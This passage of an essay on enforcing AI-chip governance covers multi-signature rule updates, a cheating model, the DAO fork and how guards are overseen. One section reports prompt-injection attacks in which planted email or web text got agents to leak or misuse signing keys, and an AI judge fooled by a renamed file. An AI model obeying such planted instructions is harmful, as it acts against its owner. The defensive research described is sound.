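The extension has to require more than one signature. Otherwise a state could publicly sign a stricter update, then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres, where the devices couldn't detect that newer rules existed. Inspectors could ask each device to attest to its version, but the state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting updates. With only three approvers, even a majority rule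 lets any two block an extension until the third meets their demands.

A majority also can't do much about a state that has escaped the rules. It can keep the other states' chips running under the old rules, but releasing them from those rules takes every signature, including the cheat's. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when cheating would be worthwhile. Let preserving the present balance of power be worth 1 to each of two states, and winning an AI race W. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both, is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first to cheat otherwise wins with probability p, neither state gains by cheating as long as

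W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If W is 1.5 and d is 10%, this holds while p is below about 74%. When an agreement relies only on verification, states can drop their own restrictions as soon as they catch another state cheating, which keeps p fairly close to one half. When devices enforce the rules, the honest states remain bound while they look for a way out, so p may be higher. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by devices, if verification were enough to control the risks. The model is crude, and the result is sensitive to W.

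### Limits on future rules

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. Under it, a device might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, roughly what people could do with consumer chips anyway, and keep allowing models that the authorities had once confirmed to be safe. A state that disliked new rules could fall back on the baseline, although a major state would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. The baseline would be hard to build into early devices, and it could become too permissive as better algorithms allowed small clusters to do more.

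On the proof-gated chip, some limits on future rules could be theorems. Let F be the set of jobs that the current rules allow, F′ the set that the new rules would allow, and B the baseline. The chip could reject an update, even one with every signature, unless it came with a proof that

B ⊆ F′

which means that the new rules still permit everything in the baseline. Requiring F ⊆ F′ instead would give what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, since the rules could then only become looser. They note that making updates optional has nearly the same effect, because users would install only updates that gave them more freedom. But with optional updates nobody could make a lab install a security fix, and with either method nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared.

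Other limits are much harder to write down. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on future rules that favour or harm particular states. A limit on one type of chip may affect only the country that uses that chip, even if the limit doesn't mention any country.

The original dilemma also applies to the part of the chip that enforces these limits. If a signed update can replace that part, the approvers can remove a limit in one update and violate it in the next. If no update can replace it, its mistakes are permanent. This is still progress, because a one-line condition is much easier to get right the first time than 5,000 lines about pathogens.

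### Signing what the owner didn't intend

A holder can be honest, keep the key safe and still sign the wrong thing. This is a growing problem now that AI agents sign software and documents on people's behalf. Many agents keep the private key in an ordinary file. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) mention in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that early in 2026 OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, lost private keys in under five minutes because of instructions an attacker had put in an email.

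A hardware keystore prevents that kind of theft because the chip signs on request but never releases the key. However, it signs any request that comes through a valid session and has no way to check whether the owner wants it. An attacker can therefore use the key without stealing it, by planting instructions in a web page that persuade the agent to request a signature.

Sambrook and Sovio built several checks around a keystore and tested them on three AI models that were prone to following planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the checks and never succeeded with all of them in place. The most reliable check is a commitment, in which the owner records the hash of the exact document to be signed before the agent reads anything. The system then refuses to sign anything else.

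This works only if the document already exists. When the owner asks an agent to find and fix a bug, there is nothing to hash yet, so the system asks a person to approve the result. It also has an AI judge that compares each request with the owner's instructions, but the judge was easy to fool. When the owner expected contract.txt and the agent submitted contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the judge approved it in all 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio's guarantee therefore relies on asking a person whenever the owner has committed to nothing in advance, not on the judge.

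Rule updates suit the commitment method. The approvers can agree on a text and publish its hash, and each can then ensure that its keystore signs only that text. But somebody still has to understand the text. If five governments all used the same AI model to review a long update, one well-placed sentence might make all five reviews wrong, and the update would have five valid signatures without five independent reviews.

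### Trust that several people won't collude

Splitting a key replaces trust in one agent with trust that several will not collude, so the chain of enforcement still doesn't end in a device. This is usually an improvement, because a conspirator has to approach several people and any of them may report it. If each independently has an even chance of doing so, someone who needs three accomplices has a one in eight chance of recruiting them without being reported.

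The holders of an update key still have to be honest, careful and available for as long as the chips are in use. That is a heavier demand than in a cryptographic set-up, where one honest participant who destroys a secret once is enough to protect the system.

The approving states also don't need secrecy if they all want the same thing. They could openly agree to reserve the largest training runs for themselves, and every signature on the new rules would be valid. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller states act together as one more approver. That would give those states a veto and make decisions slower, but it would not protect people whose interests none of the approvers shares.

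## Who carries out the verdict and who can overrule it

A proof checker outputs yes or no, and something else has to act on the answer. The proof-gated chip acts as a gate because one of its circuits blocks a job from loading after a no. With an attestation, a regulator only learns what a chip is running and then decides what to do about it. A smart contract also acts automatically, but it controls only assets that exist as entries in a ledger, such as digital coins, so it can't evict a tenant, for example.

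| Device | What happens after a "no" | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The job doesn't run | Anyone who alters the chip or has another one |
| Report | Somebody receives a message | Whoever receives the message |
| Smart contract | The coins don't move | The people who run the ledger, if enough of them agree |

### Gates and reports

In the agreements between states that Aarne and Petrie compare, verification relies on reports and enforcement by devices relies on gates. A state that stops reporting can expect the others to retaliate.

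The recipient of a report can take a bribe to stay silent, as the pollution inspector did. A device can make such bribes too expensive by sending the same report to many people at once. The factory saved 90 by polluting, and the inspector earned 20 for reporting it. If five people receive the sensor's readings and each can earn 20 by acting on them, the factory must pay at least 100 to silence them all, which is more than it saves by polluting.

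Reports also leave room for human judgement. Whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result, which a chip can't detect. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip can hardly detect that it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs.

A gate works before any harm occurs, whereas a report might come too late if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive lead through a brief violation. If reports were nearly instant, the state would have to finish within hours, which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in April 2025. Gates also slow the collapse of an agreement. When an agreement based on reports fails, every chip is immediately available for forbidden work, but a state with gated chips must first break the gates or make new chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining gates and reports, with gates for a few especially dangerous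 kinds of training and shared test results for other powerful models.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that was supposed to run without managers. It launched in April 2016 as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). Anyone could send it ether, Ethereum's currency, in return for votes on which projects to finance. According to *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016), the fund raised more than $150 million in May, and its terms stated that no other document could add obligations beyond those in the code. Under those terms, the code was its own specification, so nothing it allowed could count as a breach.

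On June 17, somebody began to drain the fund. Members could split off and take their share of the ether into a new "child" fund. During a split, the DAO called a program belonging to the member before reducing the member's balance. The attacker's program requested another split at that point, and because the balance was unchanged, the DAO moved the same share again. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could repeat this many times in a single transaction. He stressed that Ethereum itself was working properly.

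The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. The price of ether fell from over $21 to about $13 within a day, so the ether taken was worth between $47 million and $76 million. An open letter purportedly from the attacker described the repeated payments as a feature of the contract and said that taking the money back would be seizing legitimate property.

The child fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing anything for at least 27 days. Buterin proposed using that time for a soft fork, a fairly small software change that would invalidate any transaction taking ether out of the DAO or its children. A week later, Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked Ethereum's users whether to adopt it. But researchers found that the change would expose the network to denial-of-service attacks (Hacking Distributed, *Posts from June 2016*, 2016). Meanwhile, according to Fortune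 (2016), a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried in effect to steal the money back and partly succeeded.

That left a hard fork, a change that computers running the old software would reject. On July 15, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. An online vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would determine the default setting in Geth, a program for running Ethereum. The owners of only 5.5% of all ether voted. Of that ether, 87% favoured the fork, and a quarter of the ether in favour came from a single address.

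The fork took effect on July 20, at block 1,920,000 of the ledger. The new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which members could reclaim one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. The transfer did not require the attacker's signature. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85% of miners, whose computers add new blocks to the ledger, were working on the new version. By then, the contract had returned 4.5 million ether.

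### The minority's chain

Some people kept running the old software and called their ledger Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still owned the stolen ether. In a declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) objected that developers had let subjective moral judgements override the ledger, and asked who could say what was right or wrong in a global community. Its code of principles included the slogan "code is law". Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, explained that the slogan meant only that blockchain transactions are final. It didn't refer to contract or criminal law, so it didn't imply that thieves should escape the police.

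Kiffer, Levin and Mislove found in *Stick a fork in it* that the old network suddenly lost about 90% of its computers at the split. The average wait for a new block rose from 14 seconds to more than 1,200, and took two days to recover. Everyone who owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both ledgers. A payment on one could also be valid on the other, so somebody who received ten new coins could copy the transaction to the old ledger and take ten old coins too. Ethereum Classic fixed this in January 2017.

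### Two readings of the reversal

On one reading, people had been the last enforcers all along. The DAO's code had force only because thousands of people ran software that carried it out, and it lost that force when most of them installed different software. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* dates Ethereum's "social layer", the people who define and uphold the network's priorities, to this episode.

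This argument also applies to Ethereum Classic, which had refused to let a majority overrule the code. Its principles allow forks that fix vulnerabilities or upgrade the technology, so somebody must decide which changes count as repairs. In December 2017 its users adopted a cap on the total number of coins, which is hard to describe as a bug fix. The chain also had too few miners to be secure. It became cheap for an attacker to gain a majority of the mining power, which makes it possible to rewrite recent transactions. Osterrieder (2025) counts three attacks in 2020 in which somebody gained such a majority.

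The other reading is that the code was hard to overrule, which is all we can reasonably ask of a safeguard. Overruling it took 33 days of public argument, and miners and users had to choose which software to run. Those who disagreed could keep the old ledger and their coins. A bribed inspector, by contrast, needs only a private agreement with one factory owner. Osterrieder describes the DAO transfer as the only manual edit of its kind in Ethereum's history.

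The 85% vote is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Only five days passed between the announcement of the vote and the fork, turnout was tiny, and the vote set a default that busy people might never change. Kiffer and colleagues also note that many Ethereum developers stood to lose money in the DAO. This gave them a conflict of interest, though a publicly visible one.

The two readings are compatible. People could always overrule the code, but only through a public campaign that a bribe could not have replaced. The difficulty of overruling code depends on how a ledger is organised, and it was much easier in two later cases.

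### From thousands of people to nine

On May 22, 2025, thieves took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that Sui's validators, who process its transactions, froze $162 million of it. They then voted on whether to recover the frozen money without the thieves' signatures. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the coins that it and its supporters had committed. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) reports that validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. An upgrade would let a chosen address act as each of the thieves' two accounts for exactly one transaction. The foundation left its own stake out of the vote, and holders who disagreed with a validator could move their coins to another.

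The next case needed no general vote. In April 2026, a thief took $292 million from Kelp DAO, which is unrelated to the 2016 fund. Some of the money was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the network's Security Council, in a single step, replaced a contract with a version that had an extra function, froze 30,766 ether and restored the original contract. The frozen ether was worth $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Nine of the council's 12 members voted for the freeze, according to Coinpedia's *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, after law enforcement had shared information about the thief. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governance.

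| Case | Who decided | Time from theft to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | Miners and users, by choosing their software | 33 days |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators, weighted by stake | 7 days |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | A council of 12 | 2 or 3 days |

In all three cases, people used this power to help theft victims, and speed matters because stolen coins can disappear within hours. But an emergency council with this power can take anyone's coins, and a government could pressure nine people much more easily than it could have pressured most of Ethereum's miners in 2016. If a similar council could suspend the rules on the proof-gated chip, overruling the chip would be about as hard as persuading the council.

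### What happens outside the gate

A lab can also bypass a gate. Aarne and Petrie say it could make powerful chips without the device, stockpile older chips, divert gated chips to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or corrupt the factory. They therefore want an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of chips, data centres and chip factories.

In the factory, cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch production continuously. Machines might refuse to make a different design without the international body's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and customers would receive randomly chosen devices, so that a conspirator couldn't count on buying a rigged batch. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices intensively, perhaps one in 1,000. If a batch contains n rigged devices, the chance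 that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 devices and over 99% for 5,000, but only 10% for 100. The sample is therefore good protection against a secret training project that needs thousands of chips. It gives almost none against someone who wants to copy a powerful AI model out of a protected data centre, because Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough for that.

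After the sale, inspectors would visit data centres at random to check that the registered owner still had each chip and that nobody had opened it. Devices could log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Intelligence agencies would look for whatever the registry missed, for instance by studying satellite images for unexplained buildings or watching for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. They have done similar work for nuclear agreements, identifying undeclared military sites for international inspectors.

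Aarne and Petrie say a system could conceivably work without a registry if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could block every violation, and nobody needed to worry about chips that lacked the devices. They consider this very unlikely when states first rely on them.

So outside the device, enforcement still depends on people who themselves need oversight. A registrar can take a bribe to delete the record of 1,000 chips. An intelligence agency that discovers how to break the devices may use the method rather than report it. The gate reduces what the guards must watch from every job on every chip to a limited number of factories, buildings and seals. But the guards still have their own interests, and the international body that employs them would need oversight too.

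### Guards who watch each other

The factory staff don't need a supervisor to keep them honest if each bloc's representatives want to catch the others cheating. This suggests that having the guards watch each other is another way to end the regress.

Hurwicz gave the simplest version, in which guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are enough for every guard to be watched. Hurwicz said the circle works if being watched makes people honest, which is a large assumption. The three could also agree to split the treasure, and then none of them would report it. Rival states are less likely to make such a deal than three colleagues are, though the states that approve the chips' rules might agree to exempt themselves.

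Enforcement can run in a larger circle that includes voters. If the police and the elected officials who supervise them are both corrupt, citizens can vote the officials out. That gives the officials a reason to discipline the police, who guard the citizens. Hurwicz's voters don't have to be unusually virtuous, since they are protecting themselves. But they need free elections and have to find out about the corruption, and they can't vote out the government of a rival state.

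Hurwicz also believed that some people, though perhaps only a few, have ethics that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to restrain others. He called them intervenors and thought some judges were among them. Ambition can sometimes lead people to stop corruption too. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials caught them with a sting operation. Nobody had elected these officials, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

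Roger Myerson, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hurwicz, gave a more general account in which an institution's rules are an equilibrium of a larger game that people were already playing before anyone wrote the rules. A bailiff carries out a judge's order because he expects to lose his job if he refuses. His superiors would dismiss him because they expect trouble if they don't, and these expectations form a circle, with no one outside the game to enforce the rules.

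The larger game usually has several equilibria, though. If everyone expects court orders to be ignored, a bailiff who enforces one gets only trouble for it, so people ignore them. The same people with the same written laws can end up obeying court orders or ignoring them, depending on what they expect of each other. An equilibrium explains how a regress can end without a final guardian, but it doesn't guarantee that the law will be enforced. Hurwicz's example of failure was Prohibition, which the United States never managed to enforce.

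### The device as a move in the larger game

A lab can break the gate or buy chips without one, a regulator can ignore a broken seal, and a government can order the gates turned off. Like a bailiff, the device depends on what these actors choose to do, but it can change how difficult or risky their actions are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden job is worth 100 to a lab and the fine for running it is 150. Without gated chips, cheating costs nothing extra and comes to light 20% of the time. With them, breaking or avoiding the gate costs 40, and cheating comes to light 60% of the time because attestations stop and inspectors find broken seals. If the regulator always imposes the fine when cheating comes to light, the lab's expected gain from cheating is

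100 − 0.2 × 150 = 70 without the device

100 − 40 − 0.6 × 150 = −30 with it

If the regulator looks away, the lab never pays the fine.

| | Regulator imposes the fine | Regulator looks away |
|---|---|---|
| No device | Lab gains 70 | Lab gains 100 |
| Device | Lab loses 30 | Lab gains 60 |

The lab obeys the rules only when there is both a device and a regulator willing to act. Even an honest regulator detects too little of the cheating without the device. If the regulator won't act, the device adds expense without making the lab comply.

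The regulator has interests too. If fining the lab costs the regulator 10 in legal battles, but voters would remove its head for ignoring a violation they can see, a loss worth 30, then the regulator would impose the fine. The lab expects this and doesn't cheat. But if voters think that any replacement would be just as bad, they have no reason to remove the head. The regulator then avoids the legal battles by not fining the lab, and the lab breaks the gate and gains 60. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though the chips and proofs are the same.

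The device alone could deter the lab from cheating if getting around it cost more than 100. A better enclosure would help, but the lab will choose the cheapest way around the device, which may be to use a warehouse of old chips. The most powerful AI systems may also be worth far more than it would cost to defeat any enclosure.

Relying on the device as the last guardian could even undo its benefits. With a reliable fine, cheating in this example has to come to light more than 40% of the time to be unprofitable. Suppose a finance ministry concludes that gated chips need no inspectors and dismisses most of them, and the figure falls from 60% to 30%. The lab's expected gain from cheating is then

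100 − 40 − 0.3 × 150 = 15

so it cheats, although nothing about the chip has changed.

A government that wants the forbidden job done for its own benefit won't fine anyone for it. Its own voters and rival states have to restrain it, and they can respond only to what they notice. If switching off the gates took new software on every chip and a public debate, as on Ethereum in 2016, they would have weeks to object. If it took nine votes and a single step, as on Arbitrum, they might learn of it only afterwards.
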